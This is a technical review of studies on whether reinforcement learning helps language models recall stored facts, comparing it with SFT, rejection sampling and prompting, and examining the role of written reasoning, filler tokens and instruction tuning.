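A model's knowledge of real facts is rarely independent, since a model that knows one thing about a famous person probably knows others. In the extreme case where it always knows both facts or neither, $K$ rises from 0.60 to 0.75 and accuracy from 0.15 to 0.19. Researchers should therefore ask the model every single-fact question and count the pairs in which it knows both facts, rather than squaring its average single-fact accuracy.

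Training also changes which pairs the model knows. Out of 1,000 pairs, the model in the example knows 360 before training and about 560 after. If it still combines a quarter of the original 360 but only a tenth of the 200 new ones, its measured composability falls from 0.25 to about 0.20, even though it does as well as before on the original pairs. Restricting the comparison to pairs that both versions know avoids this problem.

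A model may also answer correctly from memory or through a shortcut, which Balesni and colleagues call a spurious success. For instance, a web page about 1989 might mention both Taylor Swift's birth and Cela's Nobel Prize.

### Greedy accuracy, majority vote and pass@k

Whether a model seems to have learned a fact depends partly on how many attempts it gets. Greedy accuracy scores a single answer, generated by taking the most probable token at every step, so it measures whether the model's default answer is correct. For a majority vote, researchers sample several answers and score the most common one, which measures whether the model gives the correct answer more often than any other. Pass@k requires only one of k sampled answers to be correct, so it measures whether the model can produce the correct answer, even if it rarely does.

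Suppose a model gives one wrong laureate a probability of 0.40 and the right one 0.35, and spreads the rest over many other names. Its greedy answer is wrong, and so is a vote over many samples, but pass@10 is already 0.99. If training raises the right name's probability to 0.60, the greedy answer and the vote become correct and pass@1 rises from 0.35 to 0.60, but pass@10 barely changes.

A gain at $k=1$ that vanishes at large $k$ suggests that training improved access to knowledge the model already had. The earlier model must have given the right answer some real probability, which training then increased. If training had supplied a new fact, the earlier model would almost never have produced it, and the gap would have remained at large $k$. Yang and colleagues' results fit the better-access explanation. After training for direct recall, their models did as well in one or two attempts as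 they previously had in 16 or 32. Before this training, a majority vote over 32 answers helped only slightly, because a correct answer that the model rarely gives loses the vote.

A gap that persists even with many samples is harder to interpret. On Natural Questions, Yang and colleagues looked at questions that a model had failed in all 128 samples before training. After training, it answered 6 to 13 per cent of them correctly, although the training set did not contain those facts. The model could probably have produced some of these answers before training, since repeated failure is weak evidence that a fact is missing. Sampling settings can also hide answers. Yue and colleagues sampled each token only from the most probable tokens that together made up 95 per cent of the probability, so an answer whose first token fell outside that set could never appear.

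Guessing also raises pass@$k$ when $k$ is large. On a question with four options, random guessing gives a pass@10 of 94 per cent. Zhang and colleagues, who used multiple-choice questions in two of their three main tests, reported majority votes because they wanted to measure reliable access. In mathematics, a model can reach the right number through a wrong argument, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest correct answers. A base model had solved 25 very hard questions on a school mathematics test, and on 24 of them it had reached the answer by valid reasoning at least once.

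Yue and colleagues found that at large $k$ the base models overtook the versions trained with RLVR, by about 9 percentage points at $k=128$ for one 32-billion-parameter model. They conclude that RLVR made correct answers more likely but reduced the range of problems that a model could solve. But both versions wrote out their reasoning, so the result concerns $W_0$ and $W_1$ and does not show whether RLVR also narrows what a model can recall without writing out its reasoning.

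## Recalling single facts without written reasoning

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning improves recall when a model isn't allowed to write out its reasoning during training or testing. They started from three instruct models, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and used questions that need only one fact. The prompt asked for a single entity, as concisely as possible, and contained no solved examples. The model sampled five answers to each training question. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, gave each answer a reward of 1 if it meant the same thing as the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The researchers went through the training questions eight times.

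On Natural Questions, Llama's accuracy rose from 30.2 to 46.4 per cent, OLMo's from 22.8 to 36.9 and Qwen's from 21.4 to 34.1. The starting models, labelled "Base" in the paper's results table, were finished instruct models, so these gains come on top of instruction tuning. The gains were smaller on TriviaQA (6 to 11 percentage points) and on PopQA (5 to 8), which includes many questions about obscure subjects. On SimpleQA, accuracy stayed between 3 and 6 per cent, and two of the three models did slightly worse after training.

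Larger models gained about as much. On Natural Questions, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 rose from 25.2 to 41.9 per cent, the 32-billion version from 27.9 to 42.1 and the 72-billion version from 34.6 to 49.6. After training, the 7-billion model roughly matched the original 72-billion one. The 72-billion model presumably stores many more facts, so before training the 7-billion model must either have stored many facts that it failed to give or have lost points for something other than missing knowledge.

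### Comparison with other methods

The researchers also trained the three models in other ways. SFT used the reference answers. DPO paired each reference answer with the model's most common wrong answer. Rejection sampling repeatedly drew five answers from the current model, kept one correct answer per question and fine-tuned the model on it. The table gives accuracy on Natural Questions in per cent:

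| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the instruct model) | 30.2 | 22.8 | 21.4 |
| SFT | 29.5 | 25.4 | 23.7 |
| DPO | 30.5 | 23.1 | 22.9 |
| Rejection sampling | 36.7 | 25.3 | 27.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 46.4 | 36.9 | 34.1 |

Under SFT, the models quickly learned the training answers but hardly improved on new questions. On PopQA, however, SFT improved Llama by 6.0 points and Qwen by 5.1, compared with 7.9 and 5.3 under reinforcement learning, so the advantage of reinforcement learning depends a good deal on the questions. Rejection sampling also trains the model on its own fresh answers, but it did worse than reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues attribute this difference to reinforcement learning's use of wrong answers, but an experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that learning from wrong answers matters little.

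Methods that do not change the weights did not match these gains. Majority voting added little, and asking the instruct models to reason step by step helped inconsistently and less than reinforcement learning did. Rewarding written reasoning is not clearly an improvement either. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) applied reinforcement learning to TriviaQA with written reasoning, and accuracy rose by only about 3 points on average, although they used different models.

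### How rare answers become default answers

Yang and colleagues examined which errors the training had corrected. They took the test questions that the original model got wrong under greedy decoding, sampled 128 answers to each from that model, and counted the correct ones, a measure they call accessibility. The repair rate is the share of these questions that the model answered correctly after training.

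On Natural Questions, the repair rate rose steeply with accessibility. It was 6 to 13 per cent for questions with no correct answer in 128 samples, about 52 per cent for those with 9 to 16 correct answers, and about 84 per cent for those with 65 or more. A model can get a question right in over half its samples and still fail under greedy decoding, because greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step. If the model spreads its correct answers over "Cela", "Camilo José Cela" and "the novelist Cela", the first token of a wrong name that it always words the same way may be more probable than the first token of any correct version.

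Training used other facts, so it must have made many correct answers more probable in general, including many that the original models could already produce within 256 attempts.

The researchers then asked which training questions produce the gain. They sorted the questions by accessibility, trained separate models on equally large samples from each group, and measured how much of the full gain each model recovered:

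$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{subset}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{before}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{before}}}$$

Questions with no correct answer in 128 samples made up about 18 per cent of the training data, but training on them alone recovered 83 per cent of the gain, averaged over three models and two datasets. Training only on questions with 3 to 64 correct answers recovered 70 per cent, and training only on those with 65 or more recovered 31 per cent. The hardest questions were the most useful per question, but the shares add up to far more than 100 per cent, so the model must learn much the same thing from each group.

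This is surprising, because a group of five wrong answers gives GRPO nothing to reinforce. But the model gets 40 attempts at each question during training, five in each of eight passes. If each attempt has a 0.5 per cent chance of success, the model will fail all 128 of the earlier samples about half the time, but it has an 18 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 40 attempts. That chance grows if training on other questions improves its recall. Yang and colleagues found that the average reward on the hardest questions started near zero and rose steadily.

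A rare correct answer also has a strong effect. If one answer in five is correct, its advantage is +2, but if four are correct, each has an advantage of only +0.5. When the model gets a question right 90 per cent of the time, all five answers are correct in 59 per cent of groups, and the model learns nothing from those groups.

None of this explains why success on one question should help with others. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) observed similar generalisation in very small models trained on text puzzles. In one puzzle, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. The models had to learn to switch tools after the usual one failed repeatedly. When their pretraining games rarely showed the switch, most reinforcement learning runs taught it for either all nine test rules or none.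 The best predictor of whether a run taught the switch was the number of groups of attempts expected to contain at least one success, and about 35 such groups gave even odds. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points.

A model can therefore learn a general habit from rare successes, as well as a particular answer. The habit is easy to identify in the puzzles, but nobody has shown what the corresponding habit would be in factual recall. The threshold of 35 groups is also specific to the puzzles and their training set-up.

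A shortage of correct answers to reinforce cannot fully explain the failure on SimpleQA, because models trained on easier datasets, where rewards were common, did not improve much on SimpleQA either. If those models had become better at recalling facts in general and had the SimpleQA facts in their weights, some of that improvement should have carried over. More likely, these fairly small models never stored most of the facts.

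### Hard facts in supervised fine-tuning

In an older experiment, the hardest facts had the opposite effect in SFT. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, on single-fact questions. Before fine-tuning, they collected 170 answers to each question from the model, using ten different few-shot prompts, and classed a question as unknown if none was correct. The hardest group in *Beyond Reasoning* is defined in nearly the same way.

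The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and its recall of other facts got worse as it learned the unknown ones. After long training on unknown facts alone, it answered 25.8 per cent of test questions correctly, compared with 43.2 per cent after training on facts that it had sometimes got right. The model trained on unknown facts correctly gave only 55.8 per cent of the test facts that the base model had always got right. Stopping the training early avoided most of this damage, because the model had learned few of the unknown facts by then.

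SFT trains the model on every question and makes the answer more probable even if the model has never associated it with the question. In reinforcement learning, the model usually learns nothing from a question it never answers correctly, so the hardest questions are useful because of the minority that it can occasionally answer.

Later work on SFT mostly agrees. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 and Llama 3 base models on factual questions. They got the best results with 240 examples, and using 1,920 could lower accuracy by up to 14 per cent. With 1,920 examples, Llama 3 8B scored 45.5 per cent after training on facts it had never got right, and 57.5 per cent after training on facts it had got right a quarter to half of the time. When the researchers restored many of the most altered weights to their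 original values, accuracy did not fall and sometimes rose by more than 10 per cent. SFT had therefore made at least some facts harder to recall without erasing them.

One possible cause of this problem, described in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), is that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. The harm may also depend on earlier training. In *From Parameters to Prompts* (2025), the gap between training on known and unknown facts was consistently smaller for instruct models than for their base versions.

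### Recall or answer style?

A model can know a fact and still be marked wrong because its answer is in a different form from the reference answer. For example, it might give only the year a war began when the reference answer is a full date. Training on thousands of questions could teach the model which form to use, raising its score without improving its recall. The original models' prompt contained no examples to show them the right form.

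This explanation can also account for some of the accessibility results. If a model always gives only the year, all 128 samples are wrong and the fact looks inaccessible, although the model may know the full date. Training on such questions might teach the expected form particularly well, which could partly explain why training on the hardest questions recovered so much of the gain.

The SFT results are the best evidence against this explanation. SFT trains on the reference answers, so it should teach their form at least as well as reinforcement learning does, yet it changed accuracy on Natural Questions by less than 3 points. However, SFT on unfamiliar facts can damage recall, which may have hidden a gain from better form. Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding only answers that exactly matched the reference. This should strongly favour the dataset's wording, but accuracy rose by only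 1 to 4 points. They attribute the small gain to scarce rewards, which would also have made the expected form harder to learn.

Transfer between datasets is weaker evidence. Apart from SimpleQA, training on one dataset almost always improved results on the others, so the models cannot have learned only the peculiarities of a single dataset. But all the datasets require short answers, and the same judge graded those answers, so a general answer style would also transfer.

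In an outside test, *From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found much less transfer when it used the method as a baseline. Training Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, changed its accuracy from 28.7 to 28.5 per cent on Natural Questions and from 51.6 to 52.0 on TriviaQA. Qwen3-8B gained about one point on each. This was not a close replication, since the training questions were different and every prompt included a few retrieved facts, chosen to leave out the answer. The researchers were also proposing a rival method. But their starting score for Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions was 7 points higher than Yang and colleagues had measured. Differences in prompt, test questions and judge can evidently change the score by more than half of the 12.7 points that the same model gained from reinforcement learning.

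The checks on the judge point to a partial effect of style. People marked 100 answers from before training and 100 from after it, drawn from two of the models and two of the datasets:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct according to the judge | 45 | 59 |
| Correct according to people | 56 | 64 |
| Correct answers that the judge rejected | 11 | 5 |
| Wrong answers that the judge accepted | 0 | 0 |

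The judge never accepted a wrong answer, so the models had not learned to mislead it, but it rejected fewer correct answers after training. Accuracy rose by 14 points by the judge's marks and by 8 by the human marks. On these figures, about two fifths of the apparent gain came from answers becoming easier to recognise as correct. The samples are too small to establish that share, and the human figure alone has a standard error of about 7 points. The results do suggest that the judge's marks overstate the improvement in recall.

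Style and recall are also hard to separate in principle. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two copies of a small model on invented capitals. One copy first saw a set of facts only as statements, and the other saw the same facts in five forms, including questions and commands. Both then learned new capitals from identical statements. When prompted for the new capitals in the form "- Capital of X:", which neither copy had seen, the first copy almost never answered correctly, while the second answered correctly 97.7 per cent of the time. Both could complete the original statements almost perfectly, so they had learned the facts equally well.

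The earlier practice helped even when its answers were false. After training on capitals assigned to the wrong countries, a model averaged 68 per cent on two unfamiliar forms of request, compared with 1 per cent after training on statements alone. So a model can learn to retrieve facts through a form of question even if the practice teaches it nothing true. Reinforcement learning on short questions may have a similar effect. This would improve the model's access to facts, though possibly only narrowly, and would be different from learning to write dates in full. Testing the same facts in several wordings, and giving the models a few solved examples before and after training, would help to separate these effects.

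### Instruction tuning and direct recall

Yang and colleagues did not test the base versions of their models, so reinforcement learning may partly have restored recall that earlier post-training had impaired. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, found such an impairment in some models. They asked for the areas of 100 places, such as lakes, and counted an answer as correct if it was within 5 per cent of the true figure. Each model answered 8 to 12 times per wording. The first two columns of figures give the percentage of places for which the most common answer was correct when both versions had to complete a sentence such as "The area of X is". The next two give the percentage for which at least one sample was correct, with the instruct model using its usual chat format:

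| Model | Base, most common answer | Instruct, most common answer | Base, any sample | Instruct, any sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88 | 58 | 95 | 69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72 | 32 | 84 | 47 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72 | 64 | 82 | 77 |
| Mistral Nemo | 71 | 66 | 90 | 87 |

Using the chat format for the most common answer hardly helped Gemma 3 27B, which reached 59 per cent, so an unfamiliar prompt does not explain all of the loss. The loss also varies between models of the same size, so it seems to depend on how developers tuned them. On a wider task with six kinds of fact, replacing the base weights with the instruct weights lowered the scores of both Gemma 3 models by 8.5 points and Mistral Nemo's by 1.6, but did not lower Gemma 2 27B's. Khalil and Mourad optimised this system for completing text, which may have favoured the base models.

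A dozen samples cannot support the inference that Gemma 3 27B forgot facts. Instruction tuning may make a model's answers more alike, so that a correct but improbable answer stops appearing even though the fact is still in the weights. *Beyond Reasoning* shows that a correct answer can be missing from 128 samples and still become the model's default answer after further training on other facts.

Other comparisons show no loss, or even a gain, as in Zhang and colleagues' tests on medical codes. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested knowledge of how characteristics are distributed in real populations. In every model family, the instruct model matched or beat its base version overall. On some tasks the score rose from zero, possibly just because the base model gave no usable answers.

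The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) compared two versions of a cybersecurity model, giving both five solved examples. The differences were negligible on three tests. At least one of these was multiple-choice, which lets a model recognise an answer it might not have recalled. The developers left out a short-answer test, the kind closest to direct recall, because instruct models tend to reply at length instead of copying the examples' short format.

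Instruction tuning therefore affects recall differently in different models. The results with matched prompts are good evidence that it substantially reduced recall in the two Gemma 3 models, at least for numerical facts, while the losses in the other two pairs were small. The apparent gains elsewhere are weaker evidence of better recall, because instruct models are also better at following the test's instructions.

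### From one fact to several

Even a real improvement in direct recall would not show that a model had become better at out-of-context reasoning. Reinforcement learning might make the model more likely to write "1989" when asked for Taylor Swift's year of birth, without making the year available early enough in the forward pass for the model to use it to retrieve the name of that year's laureate.

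*Beyond Reasoning* trained models on questions about a single fact and rewarded only the final answer. Its main tests used the same kind of question, so the results cannot show whether training changed the models' ability to combine facts.

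## Recalling facts with written reasoning

Even the strongest models recall more facts when they can write before they answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that frontier models failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent of facts when answering directly, but only 11 to 12 per cent when they reasoned first. It attributes more than 70 per cent of GPT-5.2's errors to failures of recall and the rest to facts the model never stored.

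A question about a single fact has no steps to work through, so it isn't obvious why writing should help.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues tested three hybrid models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, on two sets of 1,000 questions. SimpleQA-Verified is a corrected selection from SimpleQA. EntityQuestions uses fixed templates, and the researchers kept four: who wrote a book, whom a person married, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. These questions have clear answers that are hard to guess. The models answered every question 100 times with reasoning on and 100 times with it off.

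Reasoning improved pass@k for every model on both sets, and for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified it nearly doubled the score at some values of $k$. The researchers summarised each pair of curves in one number:

$$\Omega(N) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{N} k\,\left(a_k / b_k - 1\right)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} k}$$

Here $a_k$ and $b_k$ are pass@k with reasoning on and off, so $\Omega$ is the average relative improvement, with more weight on larger $k$. With $N = 100$, values of $k$ above 50 carry about three quarters of the weight, so $\Omega$ mostly describes what a model can produce in many attempts. Weaker models had a higher $\Omega$, from which Gekhman and colleagues infer that they are worse at using their knowledge without reasoning. Part of this pattern may come from measuring relative improvement, since a five-point rise counts as a 50 per cent improvement from a baseline of 10 per cent but only a 10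 per cent improvement from a baseline of 50 per cent.

Breaking questions into parts can't explain most of the gain from reasoning, because about 90 per cent of the questions in SimpleQA-Verified need only one fact. The relative gain was also no larger on questions labelled as multi-step or as requiring reasoning, although there were few of these, so the estimates are imprecise.

### Extra computation

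The researchers tested whether the content of the reasoning matters by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. With this filler, accuracy on a single attempt was 26.2 per cent on SimpleQA-Verified, up from 20.6 per cent without reasoning, and 55.4 per cent on EntityQuestions, up from 45.7 per cent.

With its real reasoning, the model scored 27.9 per cent on a slightly smaller version of SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9 per cent on a slightly smaller version of EntityQuestions. If those versions are representative, meaningless filler gave about three quarters of the benefit of reasoning on SimpleQA-Verified and nearly nine tenths on EntityQuestions. Real reasoning kept a clear advantage when the model had many attempts at each question. One likely reason is that real reasoning varies between attempts and can lead to different candidate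 answers, whereas the filler is always the same.

The ON/OFF bias, a preference for reasoning mode, cannot explain all of the filler's benefit, because writing "Let me think." once in that mode did consistently worse than repeating it. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly gave 2019 as the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It correctly gave 2018 after its own reasoning, which contained no relevant facts, and after the repeated filler, but not after a single "Let me think."

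The model runs its layers at each position in the filler, and later positions can use the results of earlier ones. But because the filler is fixed in advance, the model can't write down the result of one forward pass and feed it into the first layer of the next, as it can in real reasoning. Filler therefore gives the model more room to compute in parallel, but not a longer chain of dependent steps.

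Adding filler also helps only up to a certain length. On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved until the input reached about 2,048 tokens, then declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. Gekhman and colleagues note that early studies found no benefit from filler, and that later ones produced one by training models to use it. Training on long reasoning may therefore teach models to use extra tokens. Testing this would require giving the same filler to a checkpoint from before the reasoning training, which the experiment did not do.

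### Related facts, true and false

The facts a model recalls while reasoning help it answer, beyond the benefit of the extra computation that comes with generating more text. When Gekhman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a list of facts from its own reasoning, it did much better than with filler of the same length, whether reasoning was on or off. On EntityQuestions, replacing the reasoning with the list worked as well as the full reasoning and used far less text.

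The lists left out statements that gave away the answer, but they could still mention the correct name in a different context. In a stricter version, the researchers removed every fact that contained the answer. The lists then helped less, but still much more than filler did, so the model was not merely picking a name from the list.

In one example, the researchers asked the model to name the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, it answered "Jitari Malla". When it reasoned, it listed all ten kings. When the researchers gave it only the first nine kings from that list, it correctly named Birendra. When they gave it filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

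The model produces these facts itself, so some of them are false. The researchers checked each fact separately, using Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4 per cent of answers were correct when the reasoning contained only true facts, compared with 26.4 per cent when it contained at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 per cent.

These differences overstate the harm of false facts, because hard questions tend to produce both false facts and wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared samples with a false fact to samples with only true facts for the same question, using questions with at least ten samples of each kind. They plotted the success rate with a false fact against the success rate with only true facts, and took a slope of 1 to mean no effect. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86. Success rates were still lower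 after a false fact, but the effect seems much smaller than the 39-point difference on EntityQuestions suggests.

Even within a question, a false fact may result from an error rather than cause it. If a model has already settled on the wrong author, it will probably also write false things about that author's books. Inserting false facts into otherwise sound reasoning would have tested the effect directly, but nobody did this. The checker was also instructed to count a fact as false when it found no supporting evidence, so it may have mislabeled some obscure but true facts.

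Choosing only samples with verified facts would raise expected accuracy from 27.9 to 31.3 per cent on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9 to 59.8 per cent on EntityQuestions. This isn't a practical way to answer from memory, since the checker could search for the answer itself. Gekhman and colleagues suggest using such checks in training to reward reasoning that contains true facts.

### Instruct and reasoning models compared

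Switching a trained model's written reasoning on and off shows what the writing adds, but not how training changed the model. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Hierarchical Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and Mireshghallah, 2025), the first version of their study of written search, compared three pairs of instruct and reasoning models on medical and patent codes. The revision covers eight pairs and adds PopQA, whose questions are open-ended.

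The researchers tested three prompts. In the first, they asked the model for the answer alone, and in the second, for an answer and an explanation. In the third, a structured prompt, they told it to recall where the code belongs in its hierarchy, assess each option and then choose. For PopQA, they used a structured prompt that told the model to identify the kind of fact, recall relevant facts and then answer.

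The table gives the reasoning model's lead in percentage points, recomputed from the accuracies. Each accuracy is a majority vote over three runs.

| Pair | Medical codes, answer only | Medical codes, structured | PopQA, answer only | PopQA, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 10.3 | 3.6 | 13.4 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.2 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10.0 | −1.3 | 5.7 | 1.0 |
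| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 9.9 | −5.1 | 6.5 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23.7 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 26.8 | −1.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 23.9 | 8.0 | 7.3 | 8.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.6 | 3.6 | 9.0 | 3.3 |

Some of the differences the paper reports do not match its accuracies. For Kimi K2.5 on PopQA, it reports a lead of 10.0 points, but the accuracies are 50.7 and 59.7 per cent, a difference of 9.0 points.

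On medical codes, the structured prompt reduced R1's lead over DeepSeek-V3 from 23.7 to 7.5 points. The average lead across the eight pairs fell from 16.4 to 2.1 points, although the reasoning version of Kimi K2 slightly extended its lead on PopQA. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the instruct models already had most of the knowledge but did not search for it well.

The gap narrows partly because reasoning models do worse with the structured prompt. On medical codes, the prompt raised the instruct version of Qwen3-235B from 54.2 to 63.1 per cent but lowered the reasoning version from 64.1 to 58.0. Prompting removes most of the difference, but when each model uses the prompt that suits it best, the reasoning model still leads in all eight pairs, by 1.7 to 8.4 points and by 4.0 on average.

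The comparison does not isolate the effect of training, because in the answer-only columns the instruct models answered at once while the reasoning models still reasoned internally first. DeepSeek-V3.1 is a hybrid model, so its 26.8-point difference, the largest in the table, is between two modes of the same model weights.

The prompt for an explanation doesn't fix this, because its template puts the answer before the explanation. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave the wrong option for code 57.95, then wrote an explanation supporting it. Only the structured prompt made instruct models write out their reasoning before answering. Its benefit could come from following the hierarchy or simply from reasoning first, and the experiment doesn't test these separately.

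Written reasoning can also help a model answer medical code questions without recalling the exact code. For code 57.95, the urinary catheter, the wrong options concerned the eye, the joints and the heart. A model that recalls only that codes beginning with 57 concern the bladder can rule out all three. The average answer-only lead was smaller on the patent questions (7.9 points), where the wrong options come from nearby parts of the hierarchy, and on PopQA (6.7 points), which has no options.

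Zhang and colleagues tested the search itself by asking for the nearest category that contains two given patent codes. They scored the chain of categories that the model wrote, averaging two measures:

$$\text{PathMatch} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2PR}{P+R} + \frac{L}{n}\right)$$

Here $P$ is the share of the model's categories that are correct, $R$ is the share of the correct categories it found, $L$ is the length of the longest sequence it gave in the right order, and $n$ is the length of the correct path. A model that gives three of the four correct categories, in order and with no wrong ones, scores about 0.80.

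When the two codes were two steps apart, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.865 and R1 scored 0.725. R1 overtook V3 at four steps and led by 0.107 at six. The pattern was similar but weaker on a set based on a hierarchy of Wikipedia categories. R1 may therefore be better at long searches in particular, which fits the written-search view. But the patent test had only 20 questions at each depth, and the comparison covers only one pair of models.

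### Training on facts the model could not recall

To test the effect of reinforcement learning itself, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, on PopQA questions that it had got wrong three times. They chose 731 questions about rare facts for training and 208 about common facts for testing. To separate rare from common facts, they counted how often the subject and answer appeared near each other in Dolma, a public collection of pretraining text. Each test fact had more than 100 such appearances, so the model's pretraining data probably included something similar.

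The training questions were about directors, screenwriters, genres, producers and authors. The test questions were about other relations, such as composers, parents and capitals. The model started at zero on the test because it included only questions the model had failed. It answered 21 questions correctly (10.1 per cent) after reinforcement learning, and two (0.96 per cent) after SFT on the reference answers.

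Reinforcement learning can therefore improve access to facts that it did not teach, but the paper does not establish whether the model recalled them without writing out its reasoning. The appendix does not include the prompt for this experiment. Written reasoning was possible, since each response could run to 10,000 tokens and earned the full reward if an accepted answer appeared anywhere in it.

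When Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a hybrid model, on mathematics with reasoning off, its answers became much longer. Its answers may have grown longer here too. Rewarding any response that contains the answer could also encourage a model to name several candidates. Until someone measures the length and content of these responses, we can't tell whether the 10.1 per cent gain comes from better recall without written reasoning, from the extra text the model writes, or from both.

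### Training the written reasoning

Ma and Hewitt, in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested whether reasoning models already recall facts as well as they can. They gave four models the same prompt with and without the phrase "think step-by-step". On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, adding the phrase improved recall by 0.8 percentage points on average.

They contrast this with mathematics, where the phrase slightly lowered the scores of three models. They conclude that training on mathematics and code had not taught the models to reason as well as they could when recalling facts. But the strongest model, GPT-5.2, improved by 1.2 points on mathematics, about as much as on the factual questions, so the contrast does not hold for it.

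Reasoning itself helped some models more than others. On TriviaQA, replacing the reasoning with an empty block lowered the score of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B from 60.1 to 45.2 per cent and that of Olmo 3 7B Think from 55.1 to 41.4 per cent. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 lost less than one percentage point.

Ma and Hewitt then trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA with reinforcement learning, leaving it free to reason. They rewarded only the final answer and its format. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on reasoning from the original model that had led to correct answers. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the final answer contained a correct one:

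| Test | Before training | SFT on its own correct reasoning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1 | 63.8 | 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | 30.7 | 31.5 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA | 25.5 | 26.0 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

The gains on other datasets were smaller than the gain on TriviaQA, but they suggest that the model learned more than the training answers. On SimpleQA, the improvement was not statistically significant. A stricter score, which counted only exact matches to the reference answer, rose from 36.5 to 63.6 per cent on TriviaQA. Much of that rise must come from changes in how the model worded its answers, because the reward favoured exact matches.

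Fine-tuning the model to give the reference answers after a line of empty reasoning sharply reduced its recall, to about 26 per cent of TriviaQA answers. The original model recalled far more even with an empty reasoning block, although the scoring differed slightly.

Reinforcement learning did not make the reasoning visibly better. The average length of the reasoning on TriviaQA rose from 94 to 107 tokens. SFT on correct reasoning produced nearly the same length, 104 tokens, but a much smaller gain in recall. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model mentioned Rabindranath Tagore in its reasoning and then answered with an invented Pakistani writer. After reinforcement learning, the model's reasoning stated only that the answer was Rudyard Kipling.

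In such cases, the model seems to recall the answer directly and then write it in the reasoning block. Ma and Hewitt did not test the trained model with an empty reasoning block, so they cannot say how much of its improvement would remain without written reasoning. They set out to train reasoning, but their results are at least as consistent with easier recall without written reasoning as with better search.

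### Does learning from wrong answers matter?

Studies disagree about why reinforcement learning works better than SFT. Yang and colleagues attribute its lead over rejection sampling partly to its use of wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues found almost no difference between the two methods. These are their results on the 208 test questions:

| Training | Correct answers | Per cent |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on reference answers | 2 | 1.0 |
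| Rejection sampling, answers drawn once | 5 | 2.4 |
| GRPO, answers drawn once | 7 | 3.4 |
| GRPO, new answers for each pass | 16 | 7.7 |
| Rejection sampling, repeated | 20 | 9.6 |
| GRPO, new answers throughout | 21 | 10.1 |

Full GRPO answered one more question correctly than repeated rejection sampling. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from −3.8 to 4.8 percentage points, so either method could be moderately better. Drawing new answers had a much clearer effect.

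The two groups disagree less on PopQA, the dataset they both used. Reinforcement learning led rejection sampling there by 3.7, 1.6 and 1.1 points in Yang and colleagues' three models, and all three leads fall within Zhang and colleagues' interval. The disagreement comes mainly from Natural Questions, where the lead was 7 to 12 points, and TriviaQA, where it was 5 to 6.

Part of that lead could come from how often the two methods drew new answers. In Yang and colleagues' rejection sampling, the model answered the whole training set, trained on the correct answers for one pass and then started again. Their GRPO drew new answers for each batch of 128 questions, or about 78 times in one pass through 10,000 questions. By the end of a pass, rejection sampling was training the model on answers from an older version of itself. In Zhang and colleagues' GRPO runs, drawing new answers throughout gave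 five more correct answers than drawing them once per pass, although that difference could be due to chance.

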